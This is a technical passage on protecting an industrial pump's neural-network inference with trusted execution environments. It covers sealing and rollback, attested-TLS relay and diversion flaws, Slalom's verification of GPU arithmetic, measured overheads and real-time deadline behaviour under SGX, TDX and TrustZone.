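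Encryption cannot replace the version check any more than a signature can, because an older file encrypted with the same key still decrypts correctly.

The enclave can also include the model in its evidence. It creates a key pair for signing scores and requests a second quote with the report data

d = H(n ‖ v ‖ m ‖ p)

where ‖ means joining values end to end, n is a new nonce, v is the version, m is the model's hash and p is the public half of the signing key. The hardware's signature then links the program, the model and the key behind each score. Each signed score should also carry the version number. Otherwise an intruder could block the update and keep the old enclave running with version 6, and its scores would still have valid signatures.

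### Restoring an older sealed model

The pump's model should be able to restart when the network is down, so the enclave must store its model key and settings locally. Intel's manual describes a key, specific to the enclave and the machine, that an enclave can request to protect data it stores outside. Protecting data this way is called sealing. After a restart, the same program on the same processor can obtain the same key and read the data, and if the key is tied to MRENCLAVE, a different program cannot obtain it.

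Sealing does not guarantee that a file is the latest version. Suppose the enclave seals version 6 of the model in March. In June the waterworks installs version 7 because version 6 misses one kind of bearing damage. An intruder who copied the March file cuts the power, puts the file back and restarts the server. The sealing key has not changed, so the file opens and passes its integrity check. The file contains the number 6 and the hash of version 6, which match the old model. The enclave lost its memory when the power went off, so it has nothing newer to compare them with.

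The enclave needs a record that the intruder cannot set back. It could get the current version from the verifier at every start, but then it could not start offline. A hardware counter that only rises would work offline. The enclave would write the counter's value into each sealed file and reject any file with a value lower than the counter's. However, if the power failed after the counter rose but before the new file was safely on disk, the enclave would reject the only file it had. For the pump, the device that checks signatures in front of the PLC could store the highest version it has received and reject scores from anything older, so the old model could still start but could no longer influence the pump.

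### When the proof comes from another machine

Most systems would run attestation over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the two sides agree on keys, and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation quote. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains the central requirement that the environment the client approves must also be the one that receives its data. Valid evidence from one machine does not protect the data if the connection ends at another.

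*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced Intel's RA-TLS, put the attestation evidence inside the server's certificate to stop a compromised machine from passing off another machine's properties as its own. Two lines of work published in 2026 found that this and later designs still leave gaps.

The first is diversion. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed RA-TLS and a draft standard called TLS-a, which both send attestation evidence in place of an ordinary certificate. The client learns that the right program is running on genuine hardware, but not whose hardware it is. In the resulting attack, described in Sardar's guidelines, someone who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world and can redirect network traffic sends the client to that machine. In the pump example, the attacker could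 buy a used server, extract its key and forge a quote with the approved MRENCLAVE. The verifier would then hand over the model key. If the waterworks also accepted the signing key named in that quote, the attacker could sign false scores.

Sardar attributes diversion to evidence that lacks a unique hardware identifier. A waterworks can address this more easily than a cloud customer because it owns a limited number of edge servers and can list their identifiers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) applies the same principle by having the client verify which organisation a machine belongs to.

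The second gap is the relay attack, which needs no stolen attestation key. The attacker presents genuine evidence from a genuine enclave as their own. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examined seven ways of tying a quote to a TLS connection during the handshake. All seven failed when analysed with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

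In the simplest case, a method puts the client's TLS nonce in the quote. An attacker answers the client's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave and receives a valid quote containing it. The client accepts the quote and sends its secrets to the attacker.

Other methods tie the quote to more of the handshake. TLS derives its keys in stages, starting with a shared secret, then a handshake key, and finally the application key that protects the actual data. The table shows the latest stage that each method ties the quote to.

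| What the quote contains | Where it was in use | Latest stage tied to the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the start of the handshake | – | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and an industry test project | None |
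| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft internet standard | Shared secret |

The team's improved method bound the quote to the handshake key, but no method bound it to the application key. The application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that contains the quote, so the quote cannot contain anything derived from that key.

How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker can get the server's temporary TLS key. CVEFeed's copy of the public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697*, rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, where the attacker must first extract that key. *TEE Anchor* argues that sound designs include data such as the server's certificate in the quote and that, under its assumptions, the key would leak only through a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) maintain in *Intra-handshake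 (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that relay attacks work without physical access, and the earlier slides mention leaks through software bugs or through keys that a server receives from outside.

The second view seems safer for planning. Heartbleed, a bug found in 2014, exposed the private keys of many web servers to remote attackers. But the team's further claim that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing relies heavily on severity scores. The team compares a score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP, but two major physical attacks in the same comparison have no score.

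### The standards response

The proposed remedy is for the server to attest after an ordinary TLS handshake, using a quote that contains a value derived from the finished session's secrets. A relay involves two sessions, one between the client and the attacker and one between the attacker and the genuine enclave, and each session has its own value. The enclave's quote contains the value from the second session, which doesn't match the value from the client's session, so the client's check fails.

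The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet technical standards, has a working group on the problem called *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Its draft charter calls for fresh evidence on each connection and formal analysis alongside the specification, and rules out changes to TLS's existing messages. At a meeting in November 2025, the responsible area director said that nothing was excluded yet, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*.

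Some vendors moved faster. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report that the industry test project shut down its vulnerable code on 22 July 2026, and that the draft standard's authors withdrew it a day later. Privasys, whose TLS libraries had the same flaw, switched to attestation after the handshake in early September. In August, Cocos AI published two further advisories with a severity of 9.1.

The dispute over the standard continues. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that still attests during the handshake but adds a later check; a new revision appeared on 5 August. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues say that the handshake stage remains open to relay attacks and that the later check would be enough by itself. In July, Sardar wrote that he knew of no attacks on the group's own remedy,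 attestation after the handshake, but that work on a formal security proof was still under way.

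## How is a neural network run with enclave protection, and at what cost?

Once the waterworks can verify which program an enclave is running, it has to decide how much of the neural network that program should contain. The simplest design puts the whole network inside the enclave. Other designs run part of the network on a faster processor outside, usually a GPU, or extend the protection to the GPU.

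### The whole model in an enclave

Ordinary inference software cannot run unchanged in an SGX enclave because it needs the operating system to open files and start threads, and code inside an enclave cannot request these operations directly. A library operating system is a layer of code that runs in the enclave with the program and intercepts its requests. It handles some itself and passes the rest to the kernel outside.

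Gramine and Occlum are library operating systems for SGX. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Gramine developer writes a manifest listing the program to run, the enclave's size, the trusted files and where to get decryption keys. Gramine then protects stored files automatically. Gramine can be slow if a program depends on a request that it only partly supports.

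Memory is the main difficulty on early SGX, which leaves about 100 MB for programs. PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, takes up about 760 MB. Occlumency, Vessels and secureTF were earlier attempts to run models within this limit. *InferONNX*, a more recent attempt by Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, uses a small runtime built on Occlum. The complete package is 59 MB, which leaves about 41 MB for the model.

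InferONNX takes models in ONNX, a standard file format that describes a network as a graph of operations. Trusted code in the enclave reads the graph and carries out each operation. A supplier could hide malicious instructions in a compiled model, because a compiled model is itself a program. An ONNX file can still contain bad weights, but it gives a supplier much less room to add unwanted behaviour.

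If a network needs too much memory, SGX has to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of the enclave. InferONNX avoids much of this by cutting the network into consecutive pieces, which it loads from disk and runs inside the enclave one at a time, so every layer stays protected. It works backwards from the last operation, adding up estimated memory needs, and starts a new piece whenever the total would exceed the memory limit. An operation that runs at least 12 times slower in SGX gets a piece to itself. SqueezeNet, a 4.8 MB image classifier, needs 3 pieces, and the 451 MB EfficientNet V2 needs 77.

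Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis measured the slowdown from SGX on an Intel Core i7-7700 desktop processor. With the whole model already in memory, EfficientNet V2 took 3.65 times as long with SGX as without it, the largest slowdown of any model. Other large models took 2.15 to 2.38 times as long. Loading and decrypting a large model from disk for each request multiplied the time again, by 3.84 to about 6.2. Partitioning made EfficientNet V2 4.04 times faster than loading the whole model from disk, but made little difference to the smallest models.

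Steiakakis and Vasiliadis (2026), in *Trusted Yet Flexible*, ran a Python program in an enclave on the same type of processor. The enclave image was 250 to 300 MB, far larger than the protected memory, but most of it went unused during inference, and SGX adds delay only for memory that the program uses. With models in memory, the overhead ranged from nothing for MobileNetV2 to 161% for Inception-V3. A comparison system written in Rust, a language usually faster than Python, slowed down more on most of the models. The paper suggests this is because the Python version reuses memory more consistently, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

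ResNet-50 took 0.55 seconds in SGX when it was already in memory and 8.1 seconds when it had to be loaded from disk. The pump's enclave should therefore load its model once at start-up and keep it in memory.

Newer server processors have enough protected memory to avoid most of these delays. Chrapek and colleagues ran the language model Llama 2 with Gramine on server SGX and measured an overhead of 4.8% to 6.2%. The overhead rose to as much as 230% when the model was spread over two processors, mainly because SGX presented their memory as a single block, so data could be stored in memory attached to the wrong processor. The waterworks would gain speed but lose early SGX's stronger protection against someone with physical access to the hardware.

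### Only some of the layers

Before server SGX, many researchers tried to save time by running part of the network in the enclave and the rest on an ordinary GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes. DarkneTZ ran the last layer in the enclave, Serdab the first four layers, and SOTER a random 20% of the layers. Magnitude kept the largest 1% of the weights in the enclave. ShadowNet kept the non-linear functions there and disguised the weights it sent to the GPU.

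These schemes were mainly meant to keep the weights secret. Anyone who owns a phone with a model on it can copy the model, so the schemes hide part of it to force a thief to rebuild it from its outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that they did this poorly. Attackers who could see the layers outside the enclave built copies 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully enclosed model, compared with 4.24 times when there was no enclave. *Amulet* (2025) reports that researchers later found serious flaws in schemes that disguise the weights outside the enclave.

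Integrity is harder to protect by putting only some layers in the enclave, because a prediction depends on every layer. Suppose the last layer of the pump model runs in the enclave and the earlier layers run on a GPU, which passes 100 numbers to the last layer. An intruder can record those numbers while the bearing is healthy and send them again after it is damaged. The enclave then calculates a healthy score and signs it, even though its weights are still secret and correct. Enclosing the first layers instead would leave the last layer's constant exposed.

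Some schemes address tampering. AegisDNN chooses which layers to place in the enclave based on how much damage faults in them would cause. This lowers the risk but leaves the other layers exposed. SOTER checks the GPU's results, and Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis report that these checks can multiply latency by up to 1.27.

### Checking the GPU's arithmetic

An enclave can safely use an untrusted GPU if checking a result takes much less work than calculating it. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a neural network, has this property. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) built a system based on a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

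The enclave gives the GPU two n × n matrices, A and B, and the GPU returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The enclave then draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Because it calculates Br first, it only has to multiply matrices by vectors. The check takes three such products of n² multiplications each, or 3n² in total, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of 1 billion.

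A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, let D = C − AB, which has at least one non-zero entry. The wrong result passes only if Dr = 0. Take a row of D with a non-zero entry d_j. For this row to give zero,

d_1r_1 + d_2r_2 + … + d_nr_n = 0

Only one value of r_j satisfies this equation for any given choice of the other entries of r. If the enclave picks each entry at random from a set of |S| values, the chance of picking that value is at most 1/|S|. Repeating the check with k independent vectors reduces the chance to at most 1/|S|^k.

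Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix:

- A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 5], so the correct product is [4 10; 10 20].
- The enclave draws r = (3, 2). It calculates Br = (6, 13) and A(Br) = (32, 70).
- An intruder changes the top-right entry of the product from 10 to 7, so the GPU returns C = [4 7; 10 20].
- The enclave calculates Cr = (26, 70). This differs from (32, 70), so it rejects C.

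This single change would go undetected only if the second entry of r were 0. But if the intruder knew that r was (3, 2), they could also raise the top-left entry from 4 to 6. The two changes would cancel out, Cr would be (32, 70), and the false result would pass the check. The GPU must therefore return C without having access to r.

The pump's network processes one set of vibration data at a time, so each layer multiplies a single vector x by a weight matrix W to get y. Multiplying W by a new random vector for each check would take as much work as calculating y. Since W stays the same between updates, Slalom prepares the check in advance. The enclave picks a secret vector s and calculates t = Ws once, then compares y·s with x·t for each new input. For a layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, this takes 150 multiplications instead of 5,000.

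The enclave can reuse s as long as it stays secret. If a side channel leaked s, an intruder could design false results that pass the check every time. Integrity therefore depends on keeping s secret, even though Slalom does not try to hide the weights from the GPU.

Since t comes from the approved weights, the check detects changes to the GPU's copy of the weights as well as errors in its arithmetic. For example, it would detect false matrix products from the altered cuBLAS library in the GPUBreach attack. The enclave cannot correct a false result without recomputing it, so an intruder can still leave the pump without a score.

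The comparison has to be exact, but ordinary decimal arithmetic rounds its results. Slalom therefore multiplies inputs and weights by 2⁸, rounds them to integers and calculates modulo a prime number. This lowered the tested models' accuracy by less than 0.5%. Slalom runs the check twice per layer, choosing each entry of the random vector from about a million possible values. In a 50-layer network, a wrong calculation has less than one chance in 22 billion of passing.

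Freivalds' check does not work for non-linear functions. It relies on a linear layer giving the same answer whether the enclave combines values before or after the multiplication. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not have this property. Adding 3 and −3 gives 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying ReLU first gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The enclave therefore has to calculate ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) and the pump's final logistic function itself. In the image classifier VGG16, non-linear functions make up only about 1.5% of the calculation.

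Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as a network running entirely in early SGX. Part of the gain came from needing less protected memory, which fell from 550 MB to 36 MB for VGG16. The speed-up would probably be different on server SGX, where protected memory is not scarce. An unprotected GPU was still at least 2.5 times faster than Slalom. Slalom would do little for the pump, whose model is small enough to run in the enclave, but a camera inspecting products on a fast conveyor might need the GPU.

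### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Cybernetica's *Machine Learning on Confidential VMs* (2025), a design for detecting attacks on networks, favours confidential virtual machines because they make existing software easier to use. Their drawback under TDX is that a virtual machine has no permanent sealing key like SGX's, so after a reboot it has to get its storage key from elsewhere through remote attestation. For example, a model running at a waterworks pump could not restart if its key were held in the waterworks' offices and the network were down.

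Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7% for Llama 2 running under TDX on a single server processor. Ordinary virtualisation alone added 1.8% to 5.4%. The overhead rose to 12% to 24% on two processors, partly because data passing between them has to be encrypted.

Larger models may also need a GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that works with a confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the two connect. The GPU starts in a protected state and produces its own attestation report, which the verifier checks along with the virtual machine's quote. The GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed. All data and commands between the processor and GPU then travel encrypted, with a tag that exposes any change.

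This arrangement protects the whole network but adds the GPU and its driver to the TCB. Physical protection varies between GPU generations. Chrapek and colleagues note that the Hopper H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, while Blackwell encrypts both. The GPU's evidence also depends on the processor's attestation, which the TEE.fail attack has undermined.

Recent measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two language models on a rented cloud machine. Those percentages divide the loss by the throughput with protection, whereas the table below divides it by the throughput without protection.

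| Study | GPU and setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One Blackwell B200, standard software, Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software, Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
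| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% to 3% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overhead figures, but they also explain what causes the higher ones. The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed in confidential mode, but sending it each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. Standard software also made the GPU wait for each piece of output to be copied back before starting the next step. The modified software moved that copying to a separate thread.

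Sending many commands as one recorded batch, called a CUDA graph, removes most of the delay that confidential mode adds to sending commands. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when the processor sent the commands separately and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as a graph. The added delay of 12 microseconds per command is a minimum. It accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds of delay measured when the processor sent the commands separately.

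All these tests used language models, which require a lot of arithmetic per GPU command. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on NVIDIA's H200 that the slowdown from confidential mode shrinks as inputs and batches grow. The pump's network, by contrast, processes one small input at a time. If it needed 20 commands, confidential mode would add at least 0.24 milliseconds. That could easily double a tiny network's running time, but it is a small part of the 100 milliseconds between scores.

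Price is a bigger obstacle at a pumping station. Chrapek and colleagues tested an H100, which costs about $30,000, and found that confidential GPUs could cost up to twice as much per unit of output as TDX on a processor when batches were small. A confidential GPU makes more sense in a central server room that analyses data from many sites.

The overheads in the next table come from different models and machines, so they are only roughly comparable. "TCB" here means what the owner must trust besides the processor.

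| Design | Integrity coverage | TCB | Overhead | Suitability for edge hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in SGX | Every layer | Runtime and library operating system; 59 MB for InferONNX, 250–300 MB with Python | Up to 3.65 times the running time on early SGX with the model in memory; about 5–6% on one server processor | Good for small models, but early SGX exists only on older processors |
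| Some layers in SGX | Enclosed layers only, unless the enclave checks the others | Code for the enclosed layers and any library operating system | Depends on the split | Works with an ordinary GPU, but leaves the result open to tampering |
| Slalom | Every layer; the enclave checks linear layers and calculates the rest | Small inference library in the enclave | At least 2.5 times slower than an unprotected GPU | Useful where a site has SGX and an ordinary GPU, and the model is too slow without the GPU |
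| Confidential virtual machine, no GPU | Every layer, unless an intruder breaks into the guest | Guest operating system, drivers and services | 5.5–10.7% with TDX on one processor | Practical on a recent server; restarting needs an outside key with TDX |
| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | Every layer, with the same exception | The same, plus the GPU, its firmware and driver | Under 1% to 39% for language models | Poor at small sites because it needs a data-centre GPU |

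## Can protected inference meet a controller's deadlines?

The pump's model is small enough to run several times slower than normal and still finish well within 100 milliseconds. But a controller also depends on the slowest runs finishing on time, and average overheads do not show how late a score can be.

A real-time system must produce correct results by a deadline, the latest acceptable time. Missing a deadline can have severe consequences in a hard real-time system, such as an aircraft's controls, while a soft real-time system, such as a video player, can tolerate some misses. Jitter is the variation in when a task runs, which engineers often measure as the delay between its planned and actual start. Worst-case execution time is the longest a task can take when nothing interrupts it. Engineers add to this time the longest possible waits for the processor and other shared resources, then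 compare the total with the deadline.

The pump's model is a soft real-time task. A bearing usually wears out over hours or days, so one late score hardly matters when another follows 100 ms later, but losing every score for an hour matters much more. The PLC's scan is closer to hard real time, because the PLC goes into a fault mode if a cycle takes too long.

### The host controls the schedule and the clock

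SGX and TDX cannot guarantee that a program meets its deadline, because the untrusted host schedules the program and can stop it. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) describes how a hostile operating system can also delay an enclave more subtly, by responding slowly when the enclave needs a page of memory or asks to read a file. The enclave's calculation stays correct but finishes late.

The host can also interfere with the clock. In *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025) point out that SGX enclaves normally get the time from the operating system. An intruder can change that time directly or through the network protocols that synchronise industrial clocks. SGX can use a trusted time service in a separate management processor, but this adds delay and gives coarser readings. TDX gives a virtual machine access to a protected counter inside the processor.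 A trustworthy clock lets a program detect that it is late, but the host can still stop the program from running.

This weakens the protection that sequence numbers give the pump's scores. An intruder could hold each signed score in a queue and lengthen the interval between deliveries from 100 to 101 ms. After about 17 hours, the PLC would be receiving ten-minute-old scores, each with a valid signature and the next expected sequence number.

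The device that checks signatures in front of the PLC can use its own clock to reject old or delayed scores. It sends the enclave a new random number, starts a timer, and accepts only a signed score that contains that number and arrives in time. The vibration data needs a similar check, or an intruder could give the enclave old data along with the new number.

### What happens on a cooperative host

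Yuhala and colleagues, who work at the University of Neuchâtel and the industrial automation company ABB, measured how SGX and TDX affect timing when the host is not trying to cause delays. They compared four ways to build a protected real-time program:

- With Intel's SGX development kit, the developer divides the program into trusted and untrusted parts. This gives the smallest TCB but takes the most work.
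- A library operating system such as Gramine runs a largely unmodified program in an enclave.
- A WebAssembly runtime runs a program compiled to a portable format. The runtime is far smaller than a library operating system.
- TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which has the largest TCB.

The study's main test, cyclictest, measures how late a thread wakes after its scheduled time. It ran on four processor cores for an hour at a time, first on an idle system and then alongside programs that created heavy processor load, frequent timer interrupts or large demands for memory. Both servers used a version of Linux adapted for real-time work. The test did not cover the development kit, and Occlum failed to run cyclictest.

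| Setup | Average delay, idle | Longest, idle | Longest, processor load | Longest, interrupts | Longest, memory load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No virtual machine or TEE | 0.005 ms | 0.018 ms | 0.028 ms | 0.248 ms | 7.8 ms |
| SGX with WebAssembly | 0.017 ms | 1.7 ms | 3.7 ms | 11.2 s | 1,113 s |
| SGX with Gramine | 0.062 ms | 4.4 ms | 63.6 ms | 6.6 ms | Some wake-ups never happened |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 0.026 ms | 990 ms | 1,365 ms | 1,365 ms | 1,317 ms |
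| TDX virtual machine | 0.137 ms | 50 ms | 999 ms | 999 ms | 999 ms |

The average delays would be acceptable in almost any plant, but the longest would not. Under memory load, one WebAssembly thread woke more than 18 minutes late. Gramine missed wake-ups when the load program requested 64 GB, about as much as the server's entire protected memory. With a 4 GB request, the longest delay was 2.9 ms. A program that requests too much memory could therefore severely delay an enclave on the same server, even without control of the kernel.

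Yuhala and colleagues conclude that TDX is less prone to extreme delays than SGX, but their figures support this only in part. TDX avoided the worst WebAssembly delays, but both SGX setups had shorter maximum delays than TDX when the system was idle or under processor load. The two technologies also ran on different processors with different settings. The team could not explain the one-second delays, but TDX is probably not the main cause, since the ordinary virtual machine had them too. The team also had to use an older TDX release because newer ones conflicted with the real-time version of Linux, so later software may perform better.

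In a second test, a real-time thread read sensor-like data and compared it with a threshold. When the data came through shared memory, the median processing time was at most 8 microseconds in the SGX versions and lower with TDX. Receiving the data over a TCP network connection took 3.3 times as long with the development kit, 42 times as long with TDX and 57.7 times as long with Gramine, but the median stayed below a millisecond.

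Shared memory helps because the enclave can read it without calling the operating system. Leaving and re-entering the enclave for each call can take up to 14,000 processor cycles, or about 4.4 microseconds on the test server's 3.2 GHz processor. But a thread that keeps checking shared memory for new data occupies a processor core. The enclave should also never need more than its protected memory.

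These results assume a relaxed threat model, in which the host may want to read secrets but does not want to interrupt the service. Yuhala and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a cloud provider, whose contracts penalise outages. It does not fit an intruder who wants to damage the pump. For a plant, the results show how protected software behaves in normal operation and under accidental overload, but they do not establish a maximum for the delay an attacker can cause.

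### A time budget for the pump

Suppose the PLC must cut the motor's power within 100 ms of the sensor finishing a vibration sample. The budget below uses Gramine's longest wake-up delays in the idle and processor-load tests. The network and signing times are invented. For inference, the budget multiplies an assumed unprotected time of 2 ms by 3.65, InferONNX's largest measured slowdown from SGX with the model in memory.

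| Step | Idle server | Heavy processor load |
|---|---|---|
| Send the vibration data to the server | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Wake the enclave's thread | 4.4 ms | 63.6 ms |
| Leave and re-enter the enclave ten times | 0.04 ms | 0.04 ms |
| Run the model | 7.3 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Sign the score and send it to the PLC | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Wait for the PLC's next read, then for its output | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | 36.7 ms | 95.9 ms |

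The PLC can take up to 20 ms to respond to a score. A score that just misses one read waits a full 10 ms cycle for the next, and the PLC changes its output only at the end of the cycle that follows that read. The enclave transitions add little delay, since even 200 of them would take less than 0.9 ms.

The second total leaves only about 4 ms to spare, and it assumes that the load delays the wake-up but not the calculation. With the 999 ms delay seen under TDX, the score would be almost a second too late. A pump that runs all year could also encounter longer delays than the longest one seen in an hour. The waterworks should therefore reserve processor cores and memory for the model, and design the PLC to handle missing scores.

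The model would not fit safely inside the PLC's 10 ms cycle. Running it takes 7.3 ms, and the longest WebAssembly wake-up delay under processor load was 3.7 ms, for a total of 11 ms before the PLC does any other work.

### Protecting the most sensitive layers

Larger models leave less time before the deadline. AegisDNN (2021) uses SGX to protect only the critical layers of neural networks that run under deadlines, which Xiang and colleagues believed no earlier system had done. The other layers run on a GPU.

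AegisDNN first runs each layer many times on the GPU and in the enclave, and uses the longest time on each as its estimate of worst-case execution time. It then corrupts the layer's inputs or weights and counts how often the network's top answer changes. In AlexNet, an image classifier, running layer 19 in the enclave gives more protection in less time than running layer 17 there. Faults in layer 19's weights changed the answer 39% of the time, and the layer took 262 ms in the enclave, compared with 9% and 1,184 ms for layer 17.

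Testing every combination of AlexNet's 22 layers would take an estimated 33 years. AegisDNN instead tests 1,024 random combinations and fits a linear formula that predicts the error rate of the others. The enclave protects a layer's input only if it also runs the previous layer, and the formula accounts for this.

AegisDNN then uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones, to find the fastest combination with an acceptable error rate. Let g_i be layer i's time on the GPU and e_i its time in the enclave. If the enclave runs one unbroken block somewhere between layers i and j, the shortest time is

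U(i, j) = min{U(i+1, j) + g_i, U(i, j−1) + g_j, copying + e_i + … + e_j}

AegisDNN considers three options for a range of layers: leaving the first layer on the GPU, leaving the last layer there, or running the whole range in the enclave. It rejects options that miss the required accuracy. To find arrangements with several blocks, it splits the network in two and combines the best arrangements for each part.

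For example, each layer of a three-layer network might take 1 ms on the GPU, while layers 1, 2 and 3 take 2, 9 and 3 ms in the enclave. Copying data into and out of the enclave adds 1 ms per block. Suppose enclosing layer 3 alone would leave 8% of answers wrong, layers 2 and 3 would leave 4%, and layers 1 and 3 would leave 3%. If the limit is 5%, enclosing layers 2 and 3 would meet it, but the network would take 14 ms. Enclosing layers 1 and 3 as separate blocks would also meet it and take 8 ms, so AegisDNN would choose that.

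Xiang and colleagues tested two groups of image-processing tasks with deadlines of 30 to 500 ms. AegisDNN missed between 0% and 1.7% of deadlines in ten-minute runs. Full protection, with everything running in the enclave, gave correct answers but missed at least 96.5% of deadlines.

They also report that AegisDNN reduced misclassification by as much as 88.8% compared with an unprotected GPU. This is a relative reduction. In one test with random faults, accuracy rose from 82% to 98%. With targeted faults, it rose from 57.9% to 93.1%, so about one answer in 14 was still wrong.

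Those tests corrupted at most one bit in a million. The paper assumes that even an attacker who controls the operating system would find it hard to change another program's memory, but a kernel can normally do this freely. AegisDNN is better suited to an attacker who can flip only a few bits.

Full enclosure also performed poorly partly because the 2021 hardware had only 128 MB of protected memory, and AlexNet's layer 17 alone needed over 200 MB. In another test, a 30 MB program in SGX ran up to 120 times slower when a 200 MB program shared the enclave memory. AegisDNN therefore lets only one task use the enclave at a time.

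The larger protected memory of server SGX should remove most of these delays, but the enclave still cannot use the GPU. AlexNet took over 40 times as long in SGX as on the GPU, and much of that gap probably came from using a CPU. A fair comparison today would need new measurements on server SGX.

### Fitting whole networks into TrustZone

Arm's TrustZone often has much less protected memory. Babar and Hasan (2024), in *DeepTrustRT*, worked with 8 or 16 MB on OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world. They compressed the networks and ran every layer in the secure world, a few layers at a time.

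The difficulty is the time each call to the secure world takes. On a Raspberry Pi, opening a session there, running a command and closing the session took about 20 ms, 18 ms of which went to opening it. A 16-layer network that did this once per layer would take about 320 ms for these steps alone.

DeepTrustRT reduces the number of visits to the secure world through layer fusion. It packs as many consecutive layers as will fit into one visit, then fills any remaining space with layers from another task. Suppose the secure world can hold 7 units of data and must run three five-layer networks, two with 2-unit layers and one with 1-unit layers. Running each layer separately takes 15 visits. Grouping layers within each network takes 5, and mixing layers from different networks takes 4.

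In simulations, layer fusion met all deadlines for up to three times as many groups of tasks as the layer-by-layer method did, with as few as one-eleventh of the visits. Babar and Hasan also added two object-recognition tasks to the 18 tasks of ArduPilot, a drone autopilot. Two tasks missed their deadlines under the layer-by-layer method, and none did under fusion.

The paper's figures for fusion on the Raspberry Pi are less clear. It reports that fusion added between 1.3 and 7 seconds to response times, which was more than the layer-by-layer method added for two of the three networks. But its charts show lower overhead with fusion for all three, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

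DeepTrustRT is designed to keep models secret, but running every layer in the secure world also prevents the ordinary operating system from changing the calculation. The pump would gain little from fusion, since a compressed vibration model should need only one switch into the secure world per inference, and its session could stay open between inferences.

### Reserving time for critical tasks

Even with efficient scheduling, protected inference can miss its deadlines if the untrusted operating system can slow the processor or block the sensor. TrustZone has an advantage because many Arm chips can give the secure world its own timers, interrupts and devices. *RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used these features to protect availability as well as integrity.

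RT-TEE uses a secure timer to regularly take the processor back from untrusted software, and it measures time with a clock that this software cannot change. A small trusted scheduler divides processor time between the secure and untrusted worlds. The ordinary operating system can schedule its own tasks, but it cannot use time reserved for critical tasks. RT-TEE also checks each request to use a device and limits how long an untrusted task can occupy it.

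In *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated a drone whose operating system an attacker controlled. The attacker halved the processor's speed, so the flight software could not finish its calculations on time. With ordinary OP-TEE, the drone drifted more than 3 metres off course and hit machinery. RT-TEE blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its path.

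A plant that adopts this approach may lack services such as file storage and networking. Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster lets a TrustZone program request these services from Linux without waiting for a response. If Linux stops responding, the program keeps running and uses its own small drivers for critical devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, Ringmaster reduced throughput by at most 3% compared with an ordinary Linux program.

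SGX cannot support this design because it relies on the untrusted kernel to manage devices and interrupts. Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding real products that use TEEs to guarantee availability, even on Arm. Deployed systems seem to use TEEs mostly for secure start-up and cryptography.

### What the pump does without a score

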